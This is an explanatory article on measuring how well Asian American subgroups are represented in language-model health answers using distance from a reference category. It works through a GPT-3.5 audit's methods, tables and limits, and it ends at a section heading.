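# Using embedding distance from a reference category to judge how well a subgroup is represented in language-model outputs

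## How the distance is computed and what it compares

Some auditors of language models judge how well a model represents a group of people by measuring the group's distance from a reference category. The reference category is a broad label, such as "Asian American", that covers narrower subgroups, such as Korean, Hmong or Filipino Americans. The auditor turns each group's name, or the model's answers about each group, into a list of numbers, then calculates how far each subgroup's list is from the list for the broad label. These auditors take a short distance as a sign of good representation.

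The auditor asks a model the same question many times and changes only the group, for example "What health problems should I worry about as an Asian American?", then the same question for a Korean American or a Hmong American. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of audit on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*. The answers run to thousands of paragraphs, too many to rank by eye, so the auditor would like one number per subgroup.

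### Why auditors look below the broad category

The interest in subgroups comes from public health and social statistics, where data disaggregation means collecting, analysing and reporting figures for the subgroups within a broad category as well as for the whole. For example, Koyama, Bullard and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Cardiometabolic Diseases Among Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in Adults*, used telephone surveys of nearly four million US adults from 2013 to 2021. After adjusting for age, sex and survey year, they estimated that 11.5% of Asian adults had diagnosed diabetes, close to the 10.9% for all adults. Rates within the Asian category ranged from 6.3% for Vietnamese adults to 15.2% for Filipino adults, with Chinese adults at 7.0% and Indian adults at 14.7%. None of the six named subgroups was within 1.5 percentage points of the overall Asian rate.

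A different survey gives lower figures but a similar pattern. The CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report* gives unadjusted figures for 2019–2021 of 9.2% for Asian adults overall, 12.2% for Filipino adults and 6.1% for Korean adults. The subgroup estimates are rough, and the Filipino one has a margin of about three points either way. For the broad category, the HHS Office of Minority Health's *Diabetes and Asian Americans* gives a newer figure of 10.6% for 2024, against 10.0% for the total population. A reader who saw only those last two figures would find little difference to explain.

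Subgroup figures also tend to be older than figures for the broad category. The American Diabetes Association's *About Diabetes* page lists an overall Asian rate for 2021–2023 beside subgroup rates from 2019–2021. In March 2024, OMB, the White House budget office, revised the federal standard for race and ethnicity data to require agencies to collect detail below the broad categories in most situations. However, OMB (2026) has since given agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. Such data may also become scarcer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a draft federal rule that would drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census.

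The same worry applies to a chatbot. If a Filipino American asks about health risks and gets an answer that suits the average Asian American, it may understate a risk that matters to that person.

### From words to vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word or a text so that words or texts used in similar ways get similar vectors. For single words, a training program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the vectors until words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a widely used early set of word embeddings trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word.

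The information is in the vectors' positions relative to one another, and none of those 300 numbers individually represents a nameable property such as age or size. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". It is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", the finding that gave the paper its title. Embeddings pick up the associations in their training text, including stereotyped ones.

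Later models, called sentence encoders, produce a single vector for a whole sentence or paragraph. An audit of answers needs a sentence encoder, which is often a separate model from the one being audited. For example, Ebrahimi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024) used an encoder called Instructor to embed answers from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in *REQUAL-LM*, a method for choosing a reliable and fair answer from several. The distance between two such answers depends on the encoder as well as on the model that wrote them.

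### Three formulas for distance

The usual choice is cosine distance, which starts from the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

cosine distance = 1 − cos(u, v)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) and ‖u‖ is the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

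Suppose a model's answers for a reference category contain 3 sentences about diabetes and 4 about depression, which gives the vector r = (3, 4). One subgroup gets 6 and 8, so a = (6, 8). Another gets 4 and 3, so b = (4, 3). For a, the dot product with r is 18 + 32 = 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 50/50 = 1 and the distance is 0. For b, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. By this formula, a is the closer subgroup. It has twice as many sentences as the reference category, but in the same proportions, and cosine distance depends only on the proportions.

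Euclidean distance is the straight line between the two points:

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …]

The Euclidean distance from r to a is √(9 + 16) = 5, and from r to b it is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. Now b is closer, because Euclidean distance also reflects the number of sentences. If the auditor first rescales every vector to length 1, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their word vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two formulas put any set of subgroups in the same order.

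Jensen–Shannon divergence works on shares that add up to 1, such as the proportion of a group's answers that falls on each topic. For two sets of shares p and q, the auditor first takes the midpoint m = ½(p + q) and then computes

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another. For example, suppose the topics are diabetes, depression and cancer, in that order. The reference category's answers split evenly between diabetes and depression, so p = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a subgroup's answers split evenly between diabetes and cancer, so q = (0.5, 0, 0.5). The midpoint m is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With logarithms to base 2, KL(p ‖ m) is 0.5 × log₂(1) + 0.5 × log₂(2) = 0.5. KL(q ‖ m) is also 0.5, so the average of the two is 0.5.

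On this scale, 0 means identical shares and 1 means no topic in common. The calculation compares p and q each with their midpoint because comparing them directly would involve dividing by zero wherever one group has a topic that the other lacks. Natural logarithms give a maximum of about 0.69 instead of 1, and some software returns the square root of the divergence, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing which logarithm was used and whether the square root was taken.

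Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues used all three formulas in the same audit. The rankings the formulas produce can be compared, but their values cannot, because a cosine distance of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.2 measure different quantities.

### Names, answers and topics

The formulas leave open what the vectors stand for, and "distance from the reference category" can refer to three rather different comparisons.

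**Label embeddings.** The simplest method is to embed the names themselves and measure the distance between, for example, "Hmong American" and "Asian American". This doesn't use any answers from the audited model. The result reflects how the encoder places the two names, which depends on the contexts in which people write them.

Getting a usable vector for a name takes some care. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a sentence encoder produces representations of sentences, while the name of a demographic group is a single word for an abstract concept, which makes it hard to place in the same space as a model's answers. Their solution is to write many short sentences that mention the group and almost nothing else, such as "She is here" and "She is a woman", embed each one, and take the average:

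g ≈ (1/n) × [v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ)]

Here v(sᵢ) is the vector of the i-th sentence and g is the vector for the group. The idea is that each sentence vector equals the group's vector plus noise from the other words, and that averaging many sentences largely cancels out the noise. If three sentences have the vectors (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1), the group's vector is their average, (0.8, 0.3).

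May, Wang and colleagues (2019) created the sentences for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* by inserting names and group terms into templates like "This is …" and "… is here". They wanted wording that would add as little meaning as possible to the inserted term. Templates also help with groups that lack a common one-word name, such as African Americans, which a word-by-word method has trouble with. After trying seven encoders, May and colleagues suspected that the templates were less neutral than they had hoped.

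Ebrahimi and colleagues built these vectors to choose less biased answers, but an auditor of subgroups can use the vectors without the rest of the method. They compared each answer with the vector for every group, and counted it as biased to the extent that it was closer to one group than to another. They then averaged the sampled answers, giving biased ones less weight, and chose an answer near that average. When the task was to select people from a dataset of students, the weighting raised the ratio of selected women to selected men from 0.66 to 1.05.

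**Averaged answers.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is a poor guide to what the model tends to say. The auditor therefore collects m answers for each group, embeds them and averages the vectors into what Ebrahimi and colleagues call the centroid. The centroid's random error shrinks with the square root of m, so four times as many answers halve it. The distance between a subgroup's centroid and the reference category's centroid reflects subject matter, but also wording, tone and anything else the encoder responds to.

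**Topic shares.** The auditor can instead sort the answers, or the sentences in them, into topics and record the percentage that falls on each. Software usually does the sorting, by embedding the sentences and grouping those whose vectors lie close together. The auditor then computes the distance from the lists of percentages rather than the embeddings. Two sentences on the same topic count as the same even if one says diabetes is common in a community and the other says it is rare.

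### Three rankings from one set of groups

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the reference category is "Norlander" and its three subgroups are Coast, Hill and Lake Norlanders. A two-dimensional encoder gives the names these vectors: Norlander (0.8, 0.6), Coast (1, 0), Hill (0, 1) and Lake (0.6, 0.8).

A model then answers health questions about each group, and its sentences fall under three topics. Every sentence on heart disease has the vector (1, 0) and every sentence on depression has the vector (0, 1). Sentences on sleep, a subject with ties to both, have the vector (0.7, 0.7). The answers divide up as follows:

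- Norlander: half heart disease, half depression
- Coast: all sleep
- Hill: three quarters heart disease, one quarter depression
- Lake: all heart disease

The averaged answers follow from these shares. Norlander comes to (0.5, 0.5), Coast to (0.7, 0.7), Hill to (0.75, 0.25) and Lake to (1, 0). With cosine distance for the names and the averages, and Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) for the topic shares, the distances from "Norlander" are:

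| Subgroup | Label embeddings | Averaged answers | Topic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Hill | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Lake | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Each column ranks a different subgroup nearest to the reference category. Lake is nearest by name because the encoder places "Lake Norlander" close to "Norlander", regardless of the model's answers. Coast is nearest by averaged answers, at a distance of exactly zero, even though its answers share no topic with the reference category's. This is because the average of heart disease and depression happens to point in the same direction as sleep, and averaging discards the individual topics. Topic shares preserve them, so on that measure Coast is at the maximum distance and Hill, which has the same two topics as the reference category in somewhat different proportions, is nearest.

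Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions and real answers cover dozens of topics, so coincidences as neat as the Coast one should be rare. Milder disagreements between the columns can occur without any coincidence, because the columns measure different things. An auditor who reported only that one subgroup was "closest to Norlander" could mean any of the three subgroups, depending on the column used.

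## A worked case: twenty-one subgroups compared with "Asian American"

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues published an audit of GPT-3.5 in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Besides measuring distances, they examined how varied the same answers were and whether they matched medical sources. This makes the audit a good test of the measure, because readers can check whether the subgroups closest to "Asian American" also got fuller or more accurate answers.

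### Collecting the answers

The authors took 21 subgroups from a Census Bureau list and added "Asian American" as the reference category. For each group, they sent GPT-3.5 the prompt "Generate important health issues that I should be concerned about as a", followed by the group's name. A second sentence told the model to be faithful to the "provided demographic features I did not specify", which is hard to make sense of, since a feature can't be both provided and unspecified. Between August and October 2024, they made 100 requests per group for ten answers each, which produced 1,000 answers per group and 22,000 in all.

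A thousand answers should give a fairly stable estimate of how GPT-3.5 responds to this wording, but other wordings might give different results. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) tested different cues for the same group, such as a name or a dialect, in conversations where a user seeks advice. The cues changed the models' behaviour in only partly overlapping ways, so the estimated gaps between groups were unstable. Those tests concerned race and gender, so they are indirect evidence about subgroups such as Korean Americans.

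### Ranking the health conditions

GPT-3.5 mostly answered with numbered lists of items, each with a heading, a colon and a short explanation. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues used a script to collect the headings. Three people then merged variants such as "healthcare disparities" and "disparities in healthcare", and the team dropped any condition that came up fewer than five times for a group. This produced one list of conditions per group, ordered by frequency. The Asian American list has 25 entries and begins with mental health issues, hepatitis B and osteoporosis.

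To compare a subgroup's list with the reference list, the authors used Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if both lists put its two conditions in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With n conditions,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose the reference list is diabetes, cancer, depression, stroke, and a subgroup's list is diabetes, depression, cancer, stroke. Of the six pairs, only cancer and depression have swapped order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders, so a high tau means a short distance.

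The paper also has a column for "Kendall-Tau rank distance", which it defines as the number of discordant pairs, but the printed values are shares of all pairs. When there are no ties, τ equals 1 minus twice that share, so the two columns contain the same information and their agreement is not independent support for a ranking. For example, Indian answers have a τ of 0.22 and a rank distance of 0.39.

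Tau also seems to be calculated from only the conditions a subgroup shares with the reference list, since the p-values in the paper match that calculation. For Hmong answers, that means 16 of 40 conditions. The other 24, which include refugee trauma, food insecurity and maternal health, would have no effect on the result. A subgroup could have a very distinctive set of extra conditions and still get a high tau if the conditions it shares with "Asian American" come in a similar order.

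### From sentences to topic shares

The other distances come from a longer process that uses the full text of the answers:

1. The authors split every answer into sentences and embedded each sentence with a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2.
2. For each group separately, they ran BERTopic, a program that compresses the sentence vectors to fewer dimensions, gathers nearby sentences into topics and picks out each topic's most characteristic words. They tried 135 combinations of settings per group. To choose among them, they looked at whether a topic's main words tend to occur together and whether different topics have different main words.
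3. They pooled the topics of all the groups and clustered them again, so that similar topics from different groups would end up together. One of the resulting clusters has the main words "exams, eye, vision, glaucoma, cataracts".
4. For each group, they calculated the share of its topics that fell in each cluster.

The study compares these shares using Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also reports a cosine distance in the "topic embedding space", but doesn't specify which vectors this distance is based on.

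Step 4 counts topics, so a topic with 2,000 sentences counts the same as one with 20. The shares therefore don't show how much of GPT-3.5's text was about each subject.

The separate tuning in step 2 can also create distance by itself. Suppose two groups get almost the same answers, about diabetes, depression, cancer and stroke. One group's settings produce one topic per disease, so each of four clusters gets a quarter of its topics. The other group's settings split diabetes into three narrower topics, on diet, screening and family history, which step 3 puts in the same diabetes cluster. That group has six topics, half of them on diabetes and a sixth on each of the other diseases. The divergence between the two groups is about 0.05 with logarithms to base 2, or 0.03 with natural logarithms. In the published results, the closest subgroup, Korean, has a divergence of 0.06. The study doesn't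 report how many topics each group ended up with, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

### Correspondence analysis

The last distance comes from correspondence analysis, which maps a table of counts. Here the rows are topic clusters and the columns are groups. The analysis calculates what each cell would contain if every group had the same mix of topics, measures how far the actual counts depart from that, and finds the few dimensions that capture most of the departures. Each group becomes a point on the map, and groups with similar topic mixes end up close together.

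If the analyst retains all the dimensions, the squared straight-line distance between groups j and k on the map is

d²(j, k) = Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ)² / rᵢ

where sᵢⱼ is the share of group j's topics in cluster i, and rᵢ is the share of all groups' topics in that cluster. Dividing by rᵢ gives rare clusters extra weight. If two groups differ by 10 percentage points on a cluster that holds a quarter of all topics, that adds 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 to the squared distance. The same difference on a cluster that holds 1% of all topics adds 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is 25 times as much. A subgroup can therefore end up far from the reference category because of one or two unusual topics.

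The map also shows which clusters each group is most strongly tied to. For Korean, Taiwanese and Chinese answers, these are eye care and a cluster on kidney disease, blood pressure and diabetes. For a block of nine groups that includes Vietnamese, Hmong and Burmese, they are dental health, access to healthcare and the need for interpreters.

### The results

The table shows the four distinct measures and two counts of health conditions from the same study. Groups are ordered by tau, with the closest to "Asian American" at the top. The last column is the group's average number of conditions per answer minus the average for "Asian American".

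| Subgroup | Tau | Cosine distance | Jensen–Shannon | Euclidean (map) | Distinct conditions, all answers | Conditions per answer, against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 29 | +0.08 |
| Taiwanese | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 26 | +0.01 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.31 | 23 | −0.35 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 25 | −0.48 |
| Thai | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 31 | −0.36 |
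| Cambodian | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.29 | 32 | −0.48 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 29 | +0.34 |
| Okinawan | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 28 | −0.26 |
| Pakistani | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 29 | +0.65 |
| Vietnamese | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 26 | −0.63 |
| Filipino | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.46 | 26 | +0.26 |
| Indonesian | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 32 | −0.05 |
| Malaysian | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 27 | −0.24 |
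| Laotian | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.07 | 33 | −0.66 |
| Mongolian | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 31 | −0.34 |
| Hmong | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.29 | 40 | −0.59 |
| Burmese | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 40 | −0.82 |
| Nepalese | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 39 | −0.18 |
| Bhutanese | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 32 | −0.20 |
| Sri Lankan | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 2.04 | 31 | +0.51 |
| Indian | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.31 | 34 | +1.18 |

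From the distances, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues conclude that Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean are "the most representative of the broader Asian American category". In the next sentence they call the same three "well-represented groups", which is a different claim. The distances bear directly on whether the answers for a subgroup resemble the answers for the broad label, and the original research question was only about that similarity. Whether GPT-3.5 represents the subgroup well is a separate question.

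### Do the measures agree?

All four measures place Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean among the five subgroups closest to "Asian American". Because tau and the topic distances work so differently, it is reasonable to conclude from their agreement that GPT-3.5's answers to this prompt were more similar to its "Asian American" answers for those three subgroups than for most others.

Below the top, a subgroup's position depends heavily on the measure:

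- Indian is third closest by cosine distance and furthest of all by tau.
- Bangladeshi is third closest by Euclidean distance, but one of the furthest by cosine distance, in a five-way tie just ahead of Burmese.
- Filipino is seventh closest by cosine distance and furthest of all by Euclidean distance.
- Japanese is third closest by tau, but only four subgroups are further away by Euclidean distance.

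Spearman's rank correlation sums up how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The authors don't report it, but it is easy to calculate from their rounded figures:

| Pair of measures | All 21 subgroups | Without Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Tau and cosine | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Tau and Jensen–Shannon | 0.44 | 0.14 |
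| Tau and Euclidean | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Cosine and Jensen–Shannon | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon and Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.32 |

With all the subgroups included, the correlations are moderate at best. Much of the agreement comes from the three East Asian groups at the top, and without them some pairs of measures are practically unrelated. Dropping the most extreme cases tends to lower any correlation, so the right-hand column probably exaggerates how much the measures disagree. Still, they don't consistently show whether Filipino or Bhutanese answers are closer to the reference category.

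The highest correlation, 0.57, is between Jensen–Shannon divergence and Euclidean distance. It is less impressive than it looks, because both are calculated from how each group's topics fall into clusters. Even with the same data, Japanese is about twice as far from the reference category as Korean by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but more than five times as far by Euclidean distance. The extra weight on rare clusters may explain this difference.

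Random error is another difficulty. The study gives p-values for tau, but these test whether a subgroup's order of conditions is unrelated to the reference order, not whether one subgroup is closer than another. It gives no error margins for the three topic distances. Many of the gaps between subgroups are tiny (five subgroups have a cosine distance of 0.24), and a rerun could easily reorder them. A simple check would be to split the 1,000 Asian American answers randomly into two halves, put each half through the whole process as a separate group, and measure the distance between them. Any subgroup no further than that from the reference category would be indistinguishable from it.

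### Do closer groups get fuller answers?

The subgroups closest to "Asian American" don't do well on the number of distinct conditions named, another of the study's tests, which suggests that a short distance doesn't indicate good representation. Over all 1,000 answers, GPT-3.5 named 25 distinct conditions for Korean Americans, the same number as for Asian Americans, and 23 for Japanese Americans, the lowest number in the study. It named 40 each for Burmese and Hmong Americans, who are among the furthest away on most of the measures.

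Subgroups further from "Asian American" also tended to get longer lists of distinct conditions. The rank correlation between distance and the number of distinct conditions, again calculated from the published tables, is positive for all four measures. It ranges from 0.16 for Euclidean distance to 0.68 for tau, with tau reversed so that higher means further away. Tau's ranking of the subgroups is closer to their ranking by list length than to their ranking by any of the other distances.

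However, a long combined list doesn't mean that each user gets more information. The average Burmese answer named 0.82 fewer conditions than the average Asian American one, the largest shortfall of any subgroup. The two figures are compatible because the combined list grows when answers differ from one another. If every answer named the same five conditions, the combined list would have five entries, but answers that each named four conditions from a pool of twelve could produce a list of twelve.

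The number of conditions named per answer doesn't follow distance either. Korean and Cambodian answers each named 0.48 fewer conditions than the reference, although Korean has the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence in the study and Cambodian has one of the highest. Indian answers, the furthest away by tau, named 1.18 more conditions than the reference and were about 35 words longer.

The authors' other test of variety, Simpson's index, measures how evenly an answer's text is spread over the conditions it names. No subgroup scored significantly higher than "Asian American", and the authors list eight, including Korean, as significantly lower. They comment that the information specific to East Asian groups "seem[s] insufficient", even though those groups were the most similar to the reference.

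### Do closer groups get more accurate answers?

The researchers tested accuracy in two ways. To check the conditions GPT-3.5 had named, they asked Google's Gemini model, connected to web search, whether each was more common in the relevant group, and people then reviewed the sources it found. To look for omissions, they compared the answers with a published review of cancer disparities. They report examples from both checks but no overall score per subgroup, so readers can't rank the subgroups by accuracy and compare that ranking with the distances.

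The examples give little support to the idea that subgroups closer to the reference category are better represented. Trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder appear in the lists for Bhutanese, Burmese, Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian Americans, but not in the Asian American list. The paper counts their inclusion as accurate, citing research on each of the five populations. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, these groups are among the seven furthest from the reference category. Trauma does not explain all of that distance, since the clusters most strongly tied to these groups concern dental health and access to care. But at least some of the difference in their answers is correct and relevant information.

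The omissions occur at both ends of the ranking:

- **Korean (close):** the answers lacked stomach cancer, for which Korean Americans have a significantly higher risk than other ethnic groups.
- **Chinese (close):** they lacked breast cancer, although Chinese American women have a raised risk of HER2-positive tumours, a particular subtype of the disease.
- **Hmong (far):** they lacked cervical cancer. The rate among Hmong women in California was 36.6 per 100,000, against 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women as a whole and 8.0 for non-Hispanic white women.

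Liver cancer is another example. Only the Chinese list has an entry for hepatocellular carcinoma, its most common form, yet the risk is especially high in some Southeast Asian groups. *Trends in Clinical Research Including Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander* reports that liver cancer incidence is 7 times higher in Laotian men, and 9 times higher in Laotian women, than in non-Hispanic white adults. (The introduction to the GPT-3.5 audit has a similar ninefold figure for Laotian women, but describes it as the rate for cancer in general.) The Laotian answers may still have covered the risk under a broader heading such as "liver health".

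That last possibility affects all of these omissions, because the lists contain only the headings in GPT-3.5's answers. If cervical cancer appeared only in the explanation under the heading "Cancer", the list would show only "cancer". This seems to have happened with the Filipino answers. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues write that breast cancer was absent from the Filipino health profiles, but the topic cluster most strongly tied to those answers has "colorectal", "breast" and "lung" among its main words. An omission is best read as meaning that GPT-3.5 rarely or never gave the condition its own heading. That is still a weakness in an answer about someone's main health risks, but a smaller one than never mentioning the disease.

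### Where the discussion departs from the tables

Readers who rely on the paper's discussion will come away with some impressions that its tables don't support.

The discussion describes Japanese answers as having "greater distances from the reference category". This is clearest by Euclidean distance. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, Japanese answers are also further away than Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean ones, but closer than those of most subgroups. By tau, Japanese answers are closer than Korean ones, and by cosine distance the two are level. The paper's analysis section describes Japanese as clustering near the reference.

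The discussion also credits Filipino answers with "higher representation and greater diversity". Filipino answers did name slightly more conditions than the reference, but their Simpson score was significantly lower, and the paper had earlier placed Filipino among the groups with the largest distances. "Representation" has a different meaning here. The paper calls Chinese Americans well represented because their answers are close to the reference category, but for Filipino Americans, who are furthest from it on one measure, the word seems to mean that the answers name more conditions.

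The Nepalese and Bhutanese answers contain 39 and 32 health conditions in total, compared with 25 for the reference, although they are described as having "fewer identified health conditions". They do have slightly fewer per answer, but neither difference is statistically significant.

The regional pattern is also less consistent than the paper's text suggests. The paper describes the groups next closest to the reference after the East Asian ones as South Asian, but it includes Malaysian and Indonesian among them. Both are Southeast Asian, and both are closer to the reference by Euclidean distance than Indian, Pakistani or Sri Lankan.

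One figure in the tables is impossible. The Vietnamese list has 26 conditions, but the table reports that 29 of them also appear on the Asian American list, which has only 25. The correct number is almost certainly 20, because the paper names six Vietnamese conditions that the reference list lacks, and the p-value for Vietnamese fits 20 shared conditions. The error has little effect on the paper's finding that, on average, 63% of a subgroup's conditions also appear on the reference list. With 20 in place of 29, the average from the published table is about 64%.

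That overlap suggests that GPT-3.5 gave every subgroup a common core of general advice and added specific conditions, more for some subgroups than others.

### Limits and newer models

The paper acknowledges that it tested only one model, GPT-3.5, and that Census categories hide differences within groups, such as regional and linguistic differences among Indian or Malaysian Americans. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the results are much better evidence about the method than about the chatbots people use today.

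No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on a newer model. Recent audits of medical answers mostly use broad racial categories. For example, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy from text alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate for Asian men than for Black men with a basic prompt (odds ratio 0.87). Both results treat "Asian" as one group, so they can't show differences between subgroups.

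*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit built on 28,800 simulated mental health assessments, has the same limitation. It uses the federal racial categories and acknowledges that "Asian" pools South, East and Southeast Asian populations with documented differences in how they report physical symptoms.

The closest recent work in method is *Mind the Gap* (2026), which also uses a Jensen–Shannon distance, but measures how far answers from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from the answers that people in Asian countries gave to opinion surveys. A short distance in that study means that the model's answers match what members of the group said. Because the groups are national populations and the questions are about opinions, the study can't show whether newer models give Hmong or Filipino Americans better health information.

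## Why being close to the category is not the same as being well represented

If Korean Americans are representative of Asian Americans, they represent the broad category, whereas if they are well represented in a chatbot's answers, the answers represent them. A short distance from the reference category is relevant to the first claim, but inferring the second from it requires an argument, which Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues don't give.

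### Four meanings of "represented"

Statisticians have disagreed about the word "representative" since the 1890s, when the Norwegian Anders Kiær began urging his colleagues to study populations through samples. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, he thought that rational rules of selection could produce "miniature populations". Some of his audience found the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote one critic who objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

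In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued six uses of the term "representative sample", which *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises. Writers may use the term to praise their data without evidence, or to claim that nothing skewed the selection. They may mean a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, or a collection that covers the population's variety. They may also use it as a placeholder for a sampling method they specify later.

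All six uses concern samples, but a language model writes descriptions of people, so it also matters whether those descriptions are true. A subgroup can be well represented in a model's answers in four senses: it is typical of its category, it appears in proportion to its size, it can stand in for the whole category, or the answers describe it truthfully.

Suppose a 500-page book about birds has one page on penguins. Penguins make up fewer than 20 of roughly 11,000 bird species, so one page is about their proportionate share. They aren't typical of birds in general, so someone who read only that page would conclude that birds don't fly. The page may still describe penguins well. If an editor rewrote it to make penguins sound more like robins, it would be closer to the rest of the book but less accurate about penguins.

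The GPT-3.5 audit can't show whether subgroups appear in proportion, because it collected the same number of answers for every group. To test that, an auditor could ask a model for a thousand short stories about Asian Americans and count how many of the characters are Hmong. Even proportionate representation can be too little for a small group. A subgroup that makes up 2% of a population would have only 20 people in a proportionate sample of 1,000, too few to estimate anything rare. One US survey that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard discuss oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, and the analysts then reweighted the results to match the population.

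Chasalow and Levy treat representativeness as, at its core, standing in for something else, and they show that this doesn't have to depend on likeness. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These men could speak for their neighbours because they were supposed to be better judges of a harvest. The reports had accuracy problems, and in the 1920s farmers began reporting only on their own farms, so it started to matter whether those farms were typical.

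A Korean American with a question about their own health needs an answer that is true of Korean Americans. This is usually called fidelity, which is how closely a model's statements about a group match outside evidence about that group. If a model's answers about Korean Americans can stand in for its answers about Asian Americans, that helps someone who wants a quick summary of the category, but it does little for the person asking about their own health.

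### Typicality rewards what members share

The reference distance comes closest to typicality, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, defines prototypes as the clearest cases of a category, going by people's own judgements. In her 1975 study, 209 English speakers rated how good an example each item was of its category, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus. (Early language models matched these ratings only modestly, according to Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*)

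Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes a member of a category typical. They used six categories, such as fruit and furniture, with 20 items in each. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of one item from each category, with a minute and a half per item. The researchers scored every attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the scores for each item. An orange scores highly if most of its attributes also belong to other fruits.

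These totals predicted typicality very well. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, reports rank correlations with people's ratings ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Yet four of the six categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. The members of each category were instead linked by a large number of attributes that some of them shared and others lacked.

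In Rosch and Mervis's scoring, each attribute adds to an item's total the number of items, out of 20, that have it, so an attribute unique to one item adds only 1. They also tried a version that used the logarithm of each score, in which a unique attribute adds nothing because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Typicality therefore gives little or no credit for what sets a member apart. In the GPT-3.5 audit, only the Okinawan answers named "aging and longevity", rheumatoid arthritis and Alzheimer's disease. These conditions would add almost nothing to a typicality score, although Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues count them among the group-specific issues that the model got right.

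The reference distance isn't quite a measure of typicality either. In one version of Tversky's formula, an item's typicality is its average similarity to all the members of the category. The audit measures distance from the answers for the category's name, and whether those answers resemble the average member depends on which people the model associates with the name. Rosch was also wary of treating a prototype as an actual object, and called it "a convenient grammatical fiction" for what are really judgements of degree. Auditors should probably also treat the single point from which they measure every subgroup as a convenient simplification.

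### Similarity has a direction

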